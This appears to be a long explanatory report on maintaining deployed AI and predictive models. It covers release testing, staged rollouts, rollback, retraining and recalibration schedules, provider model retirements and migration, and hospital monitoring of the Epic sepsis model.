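**Version pinning** means asking a provider for a particular release of a model instead of the newest one. It gives a deployer time to test a new release before switching. It could in principle have protected people from the GPT-4o update, but OpenAI itself switched ChatGPT to the new version. Pinning a Claude model would not have helped in either of Anthropic's incidents, because the model had not changed. Companies that used the programming interface were unaffected by the 2026 incident because they ran their own software and instructions around the model. A deployer that controls more of its system is affected by fewer of its provider's changes, but it has to test its own changes.

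A **regression suite** is a fixed set of tests that staff run before every change, usually including cases that went wrong in the past. It works well for faults that somebody has thought of. A simple rule could have caught the Thai characters, and a set of prompts that invited flattery would probably have exposed the problem with the GPT-4o update. A test for the Claude Code bug would have had to pause for an hour and then continue for several turns. Any suite that ran only on test servers would have missed the routing error, which lay in how live requests reached the servers. Tests did reveal the loss from the lower reasoning default, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind.

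In **parallel running**, the new version receives copies of real requests, and staff compare its replies with the old version's, which are the only ones customers see. The test therefore includes requests that no tester would have invented. Comparing replies might well have shown that GPT-4o's new version agreed with people more often, but it would still have misled anyone who only asked which reply users preferred. Parallel running is also weak on long conversations, because customers respond only to the old version's replies. For an agent that uses tools, the software has to block the new version's actions, or a customer could receive two refunds.

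A **staged release** gives the new version to a small random share of users, then to larger shares if nothing goes wrong. Since the old version serves everyone else at the same time, a busy week or a change in the news cannot explain a difference between the groups. If Anthropic had staged each of its changes separately and recorded which changes applied to each complaint, the causes would have been much easier to separate. For example, the traffic adjustment of 29 August looked routine, but if it had reached only a tenth of requests at first, complaints from that tenth would have pointed to it.

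A staged release can detect smaller declines when the model has more users. Suppose the appliance company sends 1 per cent of its 10,000 weekly conversations to a new version. A fall in success from 80 to 60 per cent would show up within a week, because fewer than 80 conversations are enough to detect it. A fall from 80 to 77 per cent would take about 1,500 conversations, or 15 weeks, even if staff checked every one. (The figure is lower than 2,900 because the old version handles so many conversations that chance hardly affects its score.) At 10 per cent of traffic, the test would take about a week and a half. OpenAI has plenty of users, but its trial of GPT-4o failed because it measured the wrong thing, and a larger trial would have been just as misleading.

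**Rollback** means restoring the previous version. It limits how long a fault lasts but does not prevent one. OpenAI could roll back within days because one change was the obvious likely cause. Anthropic's routing error lasted a month, mostly because nobody knew which change to reverse. Rolling back is also a change and can cause new problems, which is partly why OpenAI took 24 hours to do it.

A deployer should be able to restore earlier versions of its model, instructions and documents separately. If the appliance company updates its return policy and its model on the same day, and the new model performs badly, restoring everything would also bring back the old policy. The company can return to an earlier model only while the provider still offers it.

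### Is it safer to freeze the model?

Stopping updates once a system works would avoid any failures that updates cause, but aircraft accident data do not support the comparable step of giving up inspections. Scarpazza and Hutter estimate that risk climbs back above its average 327 hours after an inspection and peaks at 478 hours, although these estimates are rough because few private aircraft fly that long between inspections. Some aircraft mechanics avoid all maintenance that is not strictly necessary. Mike Busch, who wrote the AOPA column, suggests that inspecting small aircraft every 300 hours or 24 months might be safer than the present 100 hours or 12 months.

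A frozen AI system keeps every weakness it had when it was frozen, while attackers keep looking for ways past its safeguards and its customers and the company's terms keep changing. The deployer also cannot freeze everything, because the provider still controls the servers, as Anthropic's customers found in 2025. When the provider retires the frozen version, the deployer has to move forward several versions at once. More cases that used to work will then fail, and the causes will be harder to find.

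A rough calculation gives the number of wrong answers under each policy. Suppose one routine update in ten to the assistant causes 4,000 wrong answers before staff correct it, an average of 400 per update. Suppose also that, between updates, changes in products and customers raise the weekly number of wrong answers by two each week. If the company updates every *T* weeks, updates cause an average of 400/*T* wrong answers a week, and the changes between updates cause an average of *T*.

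| Time between updates | Wrong answers a week from updates | Wrong answers a week from the mismatch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 100 | 4 | 104 |
| 20 weeks | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 52 weeks | 8 | 52 | 60 |
| 104 weeks | 4 | 104 | 108 |

On these figures, updating every four weeks does nearly as much harm as updating every two years. But if better tests and staged releases cut the average damage per update from 400 wrong answers to 100, updating every four weeks would lead to only 29 wrong answers a week, fewer than any policy in the table. Careful releases therefore make frequent updates worthwhile, and a company without them has good reason to update less often.

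This calculation does not apply to urgent repairs. If somebody discovers a wording that gets customers' addresses past the output filter, the company cannot wait 20 weeks, or even long enough for a staged release to detect a small loss. But staff can keep the repair small by adding one rule to the filter and leaving the model version and instructions unchanged, then run the regression suite. If complaints about blocked replies later increase, staff will know which change to examine first.

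## When should a model be retrained, replaced or retired?

A company that finds a fault in a deployed model can adjust the model's outputs, retrain it, edit the instructions and documents it is given, switch to another model, or stop using it. An analyst using reliability-centered maintenance (RCM) would ask whether each option deals with the failure mode and whether it is worth doing given the consequences of the failure. If no option passes both tests, the company has to redesign the system or withdraw it.

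### Choosing a repair

Nowlan and Heap arranged these questions in a diagram that analysts work through for every failure mode, considering inspection first, then rework, then discard. If no task or combination of tasks reduces a safety risk to an acceptable level, the operator may have to restrict the equipment's use or take it out of service until engineers redesign it. When a failure only costs money, and preventing it would cost about as much as repairing it, Nowlan and Heap would leave the item alone, since maintenance can itself cause faults.

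Unless real data show that rework lowers the failure rate, maintenance analysts assume that it does not. A company that retrains its model every month out of habit is assuming, without such data, that retraining lowers the failure rate.

| What has gone wrong | Repair that fits | Why another repair would do less |
|---|---|---|
| A model ranks patients correctly, but all its risks are too high | Recalibrate the risks | Retraining estimates many numbers again when one or two need to change |
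| The link between borrowers' details and repayment has changed | Retrain on recent loans | Recalibration leaves the ranking of borrowers as it was |
| The assistant quotes an old return policy | Delete the old page | After fine-tuning, the search tool would still supply the old rule |
| The assistant misreads long warranty terms, even with clear instructions | Change the model | More documents would not help it read them |
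| The assistant sometimes gives dangerous advice about gas | Send those questions to a person, or withdraw the assistant | No update can be shown to make the risk acceptable |

### The simplest retraining schedule

Suppose the appliance company also has a conventional model that forecasts how many of each product customers will buy. Retraining it costs *K* dollars in staff time, computing and tests. A newly retrained model causes no avoidable losses, but as demand drifts, the daily loss from unsold stock and missed sales grows by *a* dollars each day. After *t* days, the company is losing *a* × *t* dollars a day.

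If the company retrains every *T* days, the losses between one retraining and the next add up to aT²/2. Dividing by *T* and adding the cost of retraining gives:

average daily cost = K/T + aT/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where its slope, −K/T² + a/2, is zero, which gives:

T = √(2K/a)

With *K* = $20,000 and *a* = $100, the best interval is √400, or 20 days. Retraining and staleness then each cost $1,000 a day, or $2,000 a day in total.

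The company doesn't need precise figures. Retraining every 10 days or every 40 days would cost $2,500 a day, only a quarter more than the best schedule. An estimate of *K* or *a* that is wrong by a factor of four changes the interval by a factor of two, so it raises the daily cost by no more than a quarter.

The formula can also show when to retire a model. The lowest possible daily cost is √(2Ka), which is $2,000 in this example. If the forecasts are worth $3,000 a day to the company, the model is worth keeping. But if its losses grew by $300 a day instead of $100, even the best retraining schedule would cost about $3,460 a day, and the company should withdraw the model unless it can find a cheaper way to retrain it.

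After 20 days, the losses since the last retraining have reached 100 × 20² / 2 = $20,000, which equals the cost of retraining. This holds for any *K* and *a*. A company that can measure its losses could therefore retrain whenever they add up to *K*, instead of on a fixed schedule.

### Sudden change, weak repairs and bad data

That rule is much better than a fixed schedule when demand changes abruptly. Suppose the forecasts stay accurate for 400 days on average, until a rival closes or a new tax takes effect, and the old model then costs the company $2,000 a day. The best fixed interval is about 90 days and costs about $430 a day, and four in five retrainings replace a model that is still accurate. If the company instead waits for $20,000 of losses, it retrains ten days after each change. Losses and retraining then cost $40,000 roughly every 410 days, or about $98 a day. This works only if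 the company measures the losses promptly and ten days of new sales are enough to train on.

Retraining may also restore only part of the model's performance. If each retraining removes 80 per cent of the accumulated daily loss, the average loss from staleness rises from aT/2 to 3aT/4. Because each retraining achieves less, the best interval shrinks from 20 days to about 16, and the cost rises to about $2,450 a day. Before retraining more often, an RCM analyst would ask whether retraining qualifies as rework at all, since rework has to restore an item's original resistance to failure. If a large loss remains after every retraining, the model probably needs to be redesigned, for example by adding an input it has never had.

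Retraining on fresh data can also make a model worse. Suppose customers want 80 kettles in half of all weeks and 120 in the other half. The company stocks 100, so it sells 80 or 100, and its sales records average 90. A model retrained on those records forecasts 90. The company then stocks 90, sells 80 or 90, and gets a forecast of 85 after the next retraining. The forecast keeps falling although demand hasn't changed, because the records leave out the sales lost when stock ran out. More frequent retraining would speed up the decline. Staff have to mark the weeks when stock ran out and check each new model against cases they trust before it replaces the old one.

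### Schedules and triggers in experiments

In *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023) compare fixed retraining schedules with rules that respond to measured decline. They weigh the cost of retraining against a "staleness cost", which counts a model's errors only on data similar to the cases it has to predict. For example, an estate agent who sells mansions gains little from retraining a price model when only the prices of studio flats have changed.

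They tested their rules on three real datasets: flight delays, types of forest cover, and movements in Australian electricity prices. They used the first part of each dataset to choose the best threshold or interval and the rest to test it. The table shows how far each rule's total cost exceeded that of the best possible schedule, averaged over a range of retraining costs. The average number of retrainings is in brackets.

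| When to retrain | Electricity | Flights | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staleness passes a threshold chosen from past data | 8% (2) | 6% (28) | 26% (17) |
| At a fixed interval chosen from past data | 64% (8) | 5% (24) | 38% (17) |
| Latest staleness cost reaches the cost of retraining | 11% (2) | 9% (23) | 26% (16) |
| ADWIN, a drift detector, raises an alarm | 286% (20) | 86% (24) | 74% (43) |
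| DDM, another drift detector, raises an alarm | 157% (12) | 100% (11) | 57% (26) |
| Never | 17% (0) | 141% (0) | 189% (0) |

On the electricity data, keeping the original model cost less than retraining it at a fixed interval or following either detector. On the flight data, retraining at a fixed interval cost the least. The detectors did badly because they don't account for the cost of retraining. The third rule needs no tuning and came close to the best on all three datasets.

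The savings did not come from better predictions. On the forest data, the three tuned rules averaged 66 to 70 per cent accuracy, against 80 per cent with the ADWIN detector, although the paper's abstract says that the new rules were more accurate than the detectors. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis also score every rule by the staleness measure that their own rules minimise, which favours those rules.

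*When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that fits a simple regression to the past accuracy of earlier models, then uses it to forecast the accuracy of both the present model and a retrained one. The operator retrains only if a cautious estimate of the total future cost is lower with retraining. The method had the lowest cost on six of seven datasets. On the seventh, flight delays, Mahadevan and Mathioudakis's threshold had a slightly lower cost.

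The forecasts worked best when the penalty for retraining was high. On the electricity data, Regol and colleagues first set the penalty for one retraining equal to that for getting 90 per cent of a period's predictions wrong. Their method then almost never retrained, and its total penalty was within 1 per cent of the lowest possible. When they reduced the 90 per cent to 10 per cent, the method retrained 2.5 times on average and reached 75 per cent accuracy, while the ideal schedule retrained 5.6 times and reached 83 per cent. The main experiments also relied on a history of earlier models and datasets, which a newly launched system doesn't have.

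Many companies could save money by retraining less often. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) found that models retrained periodically made point forecasts at least as accurate as models retrained continuously. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) estimates that less frequent retraining could cut computing costs by up to 75 per cent. A fixed schedule remains a reasonable choice where demand drifts slowly or correct answers arrive too late to trigger retraining.

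### When recalibration is enough

Frozen hospital models often keep ranking patients well while their stated risks drift too high or too low. Recalibration corrects the risks without rebuilding the model. For a model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome, it usually takes this form:

new log-odds = c + d × old log-odds

Changing only *c* multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. If that factor is 0.7, a patient with a 30 per cent risk (odds of 0.43) moves to a 23 per cent risk (odds of 0.30). Changing *d* as well spreads the risks out or draws them together. The ranking of patients stays the same as long as *d* is positive.

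In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) tested this on a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. They built the model from US transplants in 2007–2009, when 17.8 per cent of patients died within the year, and applied it to 10,948 patients from 2010–2015, when 13.2 per cent did. They measured performance with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for a death, 0 for survival). A lower score is better.

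| Update every quarter, using that quarter's patients | Numbers estimated | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.118 | 0.603 |
| Recalibrate *c* | 1 | 0.113 | 0.605 |
| Recalibrate *c* and *d* | 2 | 0.113 | 0.601 |
| Refit the whole model | 15 | 0.118 | 0.570 |

Refitting did no better than leaving the model alone, and it ranked patients less well. An average quarter had about 456 patients and 60 deaths, which is too few to estimate 15 numbers reliably. When each quarterly refit used two years of patients, its Brier score matched recalibration's. The study probably overstates how well any of these updates would work in practice, because it used each quarter's outcomes to update the model for the next quarter. A hospital would have to wait a year to learn who had survived.

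Recalibration also gave most of the benefit in *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, which covers a model for early pregnancies whose location doctors cannot yet see. On later patients, recalibration improved the Brier score from 0.172 to 0.158, and refitting improved it only to 0.157. A statistical test still favoured refitting, despite the tiny difference. Adding a measurement of the hormone progesterone, which in maintenance terms is a redesign, lowered the score to 0.150.

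Some models are best left alone for a while. In *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, a study of COVID-19 deaths, no updating method was best throughout, and in the last period the model that had not been updated gave average predictions closest to the actual outcomes. *Learning from drops* (2026), a review of blood tests for cancer, sensibly suggests that recalibration may be enough if a model still ranks patients well, but that the model itself may need to be re-estimated if the link between the measurements and the outcome has changed substantially.

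### When the provider sets the date

A company that rents a language model can't decide how long to keep it. Owners of old machinery have a similar problem when a manufacturer stops making a part. They can buy a last batch to store, approve a substitute from another maker, or redesign the machine. Meanwhile, the machine keeps running until the old part breaks, whereas a rented model stops for every customer on the shutdown date and can't be stockpiled. The closest equivalents to a stored part are a model whose weights the company can download and run itself, and the dedicated capacity that OpenAI sometimes sells for use after a shutdown.

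Providers' policies differ, as OpenAI's list of retirements, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and, for Google, Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, set out.

| Provider | Notice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months for generally available models, three for specialised and image models, and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance requires a faster end | GPT-5: notice on 11 June 2026, shutdown on 11 December |
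| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Claude Sonnet 4.5: notice on 30 September 2026, retirement on 30 November |
| Google | An "earliest" shutdown date for generally available models, and at least two weeks' notice for previews | Gemini 2.0 Flash: postponed from 31 March to 1 June 2026 |

Anthropic also publishes the earliest date it could retire each current model, usually about a year after release. These dates don't apply to customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed service, which set their own. Other intermediaries may give less warning. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, normally emails customers 14 days before it retires a model, though it may change this notice period to fit the schedules of providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

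A model can have more than one withdrawal date, as GPT-4o did. OpenAI first removed it from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it after some paying users asked for more time and said they preferred its warmth. On 29 January 2026, with 15 days' notice, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could mean about 100,000 people. Some of them complained that its successor lacked its manner. They had lost a function they valued, partly because OpenAI had added guardrails to discourage the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o.

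Business and education customers kept GPT-4o inside their custom assistants until 3 April. Software developers kept it for longer, but on 14 October OpenAI announced that it would shut down the remaining versions on 14 January 2027. That gave them three months' notice, whereas OpenAI promises six in its policy for generally available models. OpenAI's list doesn't explain the shorter notice, and someone complained on its developer forum of a shutdown "without required notice". A deployer should therefore be able to switch models in less time than the published notice period.

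### What happens when the date arrives

The time between a retirement notice and the shutdown is an unusually clear warning interval, but many developers still don't migrate within it. Kim searched the public code site GitHub for changes that moved software off retired models, and found 3,933 candidate changes linked to models that had already been shut down. After correcting for false matches, Kim estimated that 82 per cent of the real migrations came after the shutdown date. Only 9 per cent of these late migrations came within a week of the shutdown, and 55 per cent within three months.

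Not all of those programs were broken in the meantime. In a sample that two people read closely, 40 per cent of the late changes were repairs to a live product, 45 per cent were planned changes that mentioned no fault, and the rest tidied up lists of models. Public code also includes many abandoned and hobby projects, although popular projects were no more likely to make the change on time than obscure ones.

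Longer notice seems to help. After Anthropic's notices of 60 to 114 days, 89 per cent of migrations were late, compared with 13 per cent after OpenAI's one-year notice for its Assistants API. The length of notice may not explain the whole difference, because leaving the API meant rewriting code, which may have encouraged people to plan. Even with six months' notice, 97 per cent of migrations from one OpenAI preview model were late.

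Calling a retired model usually causes an obvious error, but in about 8 per cent of real migrations the program had hidden the error. For example, one app for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Several developers learned of a retirement only from the error, and an emailed warning can go to a contractor who has left. If the appliance company needs 45 days to move to a new model and gets 60 days' notice, it has to see the notice within 15 days. Checking the provider's list of retirements weekly would be enough, and OpenAI now also supplies shutdown dates in a form that software can read.

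### What to test after a forced move

Changing a model's name in the code often takes minutes. Kim found that the typical program with only written prompts needed six new lines, while programs built on a fine-tuned model needed nearly 700, because the fine-tuning has to be done again on a new base model. From 6 January 2027, even existing OpenAI customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs on its self-serve platform, so they won't be able to redo that work there. Models they have already fine-tuned will shut down when their base models do.

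Testing takes much longer. As Ted Sanders of OpenAI put it in a comment that Willison (2025) quotes, a provider cannot prevent regressions in every use, especially where developers tuned their prompts to an older model's quirks. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, describe how the software company Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a system that answers questions for call-centre staff in 5.3 million chats a month. They checked the candidates in stages:

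- **Format.** The system needs replies in a fixed XML structure. Two OpenAI models could not produce it consistently. Another model, Qwen3-32B, managed it once the prompt included examples.
- **Correctness and "I don't know" replies.** Verint prefers an admission of ignorance to a confident mistake, but not too many of them. Three models dropped out because the tests could not show that they were at least as accurate as the old one.
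- **Speed.** Claude 3.5 Sonnet took a median of 1.7 to 1.9 seconds, against 1.1 to 1.2 for the old model, and was eliminated.
- **Style.** With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B used unwanted phrases such as "according to" in 7.5 per cent of answers on one test, up from 2.1 per cent.
- **Region and price.** Claude 4.5 Haiku was the most accurate candidate, but it cost more and was unavailable in some of the regions Verint serves.

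Verint chose Qwen3-32B for most work and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for tasks that require processing files. The old prompt worked surprisingly well on the new models, and rewriting it automatically did not clearly improve it.

Verint also had to check the language model that marked the answers, Claude Sonnet 4, so it compared the model's marks with people's. On the company's own questions, the model accepted about 90 per cent of right answers but also 38 per cent of wrong ones, so Casey and colleagues corrected the results for both rates and for the small samples. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 from its own platform in June 2026, two months after the paper appeared, so anyone who repeats the process will need a different model to mark the answers.

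Answering one customer question can involve several calls to a model. *AI Assurance* (2026) lists five: checking for safety, identifying what the customer wants, rewriting the question, answering it and formatting the answer. It recommends testing each one again after a change of model. Existing settings can also stop working. The latest version of Anthropic's programming interface rejects requests that set the "temperature", which older programs used to control how varied the replies were.

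Verint's published tests do not cover safeguards, so the appliance company would have to add tests for them. It should repeat its planted-reply tests of the output filter, its questions about gas, its long conversations and its count of handovers to staff, since the new model may refuse or hand over at a different rate. It should also keep the tests somewhere it controls, because on 30 November 2026 OpenAI was due to shut down its service for running such tests and the one that stored customers' reusable prompts.

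Having a set of tests ready also determines whether the company can meet the deadline. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the software company Tursio took a couple of months to change models the first time. Tursio then adopted a fixed routine of running the tests on the new model, rewriting only the prompts that fail, and repeating until everything passes. That cut the work to a couple of weeks, comfortably within a 60-day notice period that the first change might have overrun.

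## What has monitoring found in hospitals?

Hospitals are a good place to test the comparison with industrial maintenance because they have used predictive models for years, record what later happens to each patient, and already employ engineers to maintain ventilators, pumps and scanners. The hospital sepsis model from Epic Systems, a company that sells patient-record software, is also one of the best-documented cases of a widely used model that performed badly.

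### A model that was poor when first checked

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Doctors can treat it, but every hour of delay in treatment makes death more likely, so hospitals want an early warning. Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The software scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold chosen by the hospital.

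Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model against the records of Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. They used 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019 and a threshold of 6. Their published totals give this breakdown:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
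| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. Alerting on the same number of stays at random would have caught about 460 cases, so the model was only modestly better than chance. Its AUROC was 0.63.

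Doctors had also spotted many of the 843 cases themselves. Only 183 of these patients had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to respond to about 38 alerts for each patient whose treatment an alert might have sped up.

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the difference mainly to how Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used clinical criteria and excluded scores recorded after a clinician had acted. The original model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so some of its apparent ability to predict sepsis may have come from doctors who already suspected it.

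A different threshold would not have solved the problem, because raising it would have cut the false alarms but missed even more patients, and the AUROC does not depend on the threshold. Michigan was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined three studies of the model and found an AUROC of 0.65, although results varied greatly between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

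However, Epic (2021) pointed to an independent study in which its warning system led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes for patients. The study was a randomised trial in the emergency department of the MetroHealth hospital in Cleveland, where alerts went to pharmacists as well as doctors. A model with modest accuracy can still help if the hospital organises a good response to its alerts, so hospitals have to measure both accuracy and benefit to patients.

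*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, explains that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge from them how a model performs across a population. This helps explain why nobody noticed the missed cases sooner. A nurse can see that an alert was false, but the absence of an alert doesn't show whether the patient is well or the model has failed. In maintenance terms, the missed cases were hidden failures, while the false alarms were evident ones.

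### The alerts of spring 2020

Cabanillas Silva and colleagues mention a hospital that switched off its sepsis model during the pandemic. That hospital, Michigan, paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported getting too many alerts.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted sepsis alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. They aligned the hospitals' records by the date of the first COVID-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

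| Week, counted from the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| First week | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Second week | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Third week | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Fourth week | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Sixth week | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Part of the rise in the last column occurred because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so fairly healthy patients stayed away and the remaining ones were sicker on average. But even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to 953 / 6,634, or 14 per cent. The rest of the rise came from about 400 additional alerts a day.

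A control chart might have caught the change earlier, depending on what it tracked. With the alarm set at three standard deviations above the average of the eight weeks before the first case, a chart of the share of patients with an alert would have set it off in the second week. The number of alerts would have fallen just short of the threshold in the third week and crossed it in the fourth, by which time Michigan's nurses had already complained enough for the hospital to act. The second-week alarm would have been harder to interpret, though, because the number of alerts had not yet risen.

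It is less clear whether the model's accuracy fell. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) blames a change in the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be concept drift. In April 2020, a fever often meant COVID-19. One of the letter's writers chaired the committee that switched the model off, and so knew the case well. But Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and they note that even correct alerts can be disruptive when staff are short. Many COVID-19 patients were in danger. The surge is good evidence that the alerts had become unmanageable, but weaker evidence that the model had become worse at ranking patients.

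### Poor design or decline?

Retraining or recalibration may restore a model that used to work well, but one that never did needs a redesign. To choose the right remedy, a hospital needs a measurement of the model's performance from when it was new, or at least from before the suspected decline.

Michigan's records from 2018 and 2019 provide one, and they show that the model was already poor before the pandemic. A later study makes long-term decline look unlikely too. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran the original model and its replacement silently at four health systems, including Michigan. The original's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four, so Michigan's figure for the winter of 2024–25 was at least 0.65, compared with 0.63 five years earlier. The two studies defined sepsis differently,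 so this comparison does not prove that the model's performance held steady, but it shows no sign of decline.

Michigan must have switched its alerts back on at some point between the 2020 shutdown and November 2024, because all four health systems, Michigan included, were using the original model for live alerts until they introduced the new one.

### What the redesign achieved

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it began work on a new version of its sepsis model in February 2021. The new version, released in 2022, uses an international consensus definition of sepsis instead of Epic's own. The original was a regression with the same fixed coefficients at every hospital. Version 2 combines many decision trees, and each hospital can train it on its own patients.

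Wong, Currey and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital visits. It performed better than the original at every site and every threshold. To compare the sites, they found the threshold at each one that would catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Alerted patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
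| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory, Atlanta | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

A hospital cannot safely copy another's threshold. If Michigan had used MetroHealth's threshold of 35 instead of 14, it would have caught far fewer than 60 per cent of its cases. The last column covers patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on scores at that stage, so the researchers excluded them. At Michigan, catching 60 per cent of the remaining 70 per cent means catching 42 per cent of all sepsis cases.

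False alarms remain a burden. Unless the software silences repeated alerts, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within the next 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) found an AUROC of 0.86 when it judged each hospital stay as a whole, but 0.62 when it judged each score separately. The first measure counts a stay as a success if an alert comes at any time before sepsis does. The second better reflects the work of nurses, who have to decide what to do about each alert, and by that measure there were about 24 false alerts for every true one.

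Hospitals have been slow to replace the old model. As of August 2025, about three years after version 2 came out and four years after the Michigan results, more than 100 organisations still used the original. Epic counted 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, on version 2.

### How many hospitals check their models?

The best national figures come from a yearly survey by the American Hospital Association. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71 per cent of hospitals used predictive AI within their patient-record software in 2024. The table covers those hospitals.

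| Check, 2024 | All or most models | Some or few models | Did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 58% | 20% | 18% |

Almost every hospital that did not report monitoring its models answered "don't know" rather than "no". The survey is meant for the person who knows most about the hospital's information technology, so in nearly a fifth of the hospitals that person could not say whether anyone was monitoring the models.

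Published monitoring rates depend on how hospitals are counted. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026) states that only 58.1 per cent of hospitals monitored models after launch, but this appears to be the share that monitored all or most of their models. Including hospitals that monitored only some raises the figure to 79 per cent. According to the University of Minnesota, an earlier study led by Paige Nong found that 61 per cent of hospitals with predictive models checked them for accuracy and 44 per cent checked them for bias. Those figures are close to Chang and colleagues' results for hospitals that checked all or most of their models in 2023.

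Hospitals reported all of these figures themselves, and only about half of the hospitals replied in 2024. A hospital that looks at one chart a year and one that checks every week could both truthfully report that they monitor their models.

Large hospitals and members of hospital groups were more likely to check accuracy and bias with local data than small, rural, independent and government-owned hospitals. Nong told the University of Minnesota that many better-funded hospitals can design models for their own patients and evaluate them in-house, while poorer ones buy products "off the shelf". Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals were less likely to evaluate models for billing or outpatient follow-up than models of inpatient risk. Nong and colleagues suspected that hospitals wrongly regarded administrative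 models as low-risk. An analyst using reliability-centered maintenance (RCM) would accept lighter checks on a billing model, but only after working out how its failures could affect patients.

Small hospitals also see too few cases to detect a model's decline quickly. The Mass General Brigham group in Massachusetts recorded 102 sepsis cases at its two smallest hospitals in five and a half months, or about nine a month at each. If a model's sensitivity fell from 60 to 50 per cent, a hospital that knew the earlier figure exactly would need about 190 sepsis cases to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall. One of these hospitals would take about 20 months to see that many cases, while all nine hospitals in the group together would take less than a week. Small hospitals therefore need to pool their records, as airlines did for engines, but pooled results can hide local differences as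 large as those between Michigan and MetroHealth.

Hospitals are adopting AI faster than these surveys can track. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77 per cent of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier. The most common use, at 73 per cent of hospitals, was software that drafts clinical notes from the audio of a consultation. The 2024 questions about monitoring, however, covered only predictive models. In August 2026, UPMC Enterprises' *Validation and Trust* described significant gaps in how health systems validate and test AI, although it surveyed only a few dozen leaders.

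### A committee that can switch a model off

Michigan Medicine is one example of how a hospital can monitor a model. In 2020, nurses detected problems with the model, and the hospital's Clinical Intelligence Committee had the authority to turn it off for the whole hospital. The committee was headed by Karandeep Singh, a doctor and researcher who also worked on the 2021 validation. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* gives the alert threshold for inpatients as 6, and Singh said many other hospitals used 5 or 6.

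Finlayson and colleagues, including Singh, turned this experience into a checklist that divides the work between such a committee and the clinicians who use a model. The committee tracks accuracy, calibration and the mix of patients, and arranges to hear about changes elsewhere in the hospital. Clinicians report predictions that conflict with their own judgement. The committee should make these reports easy to submit. It should also tell clinicians what it did about their reports, because people stop reporting problems if nothing seems to happen.

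Many items on the checklist are events that a maintenance engineer would follow with a special inspection:

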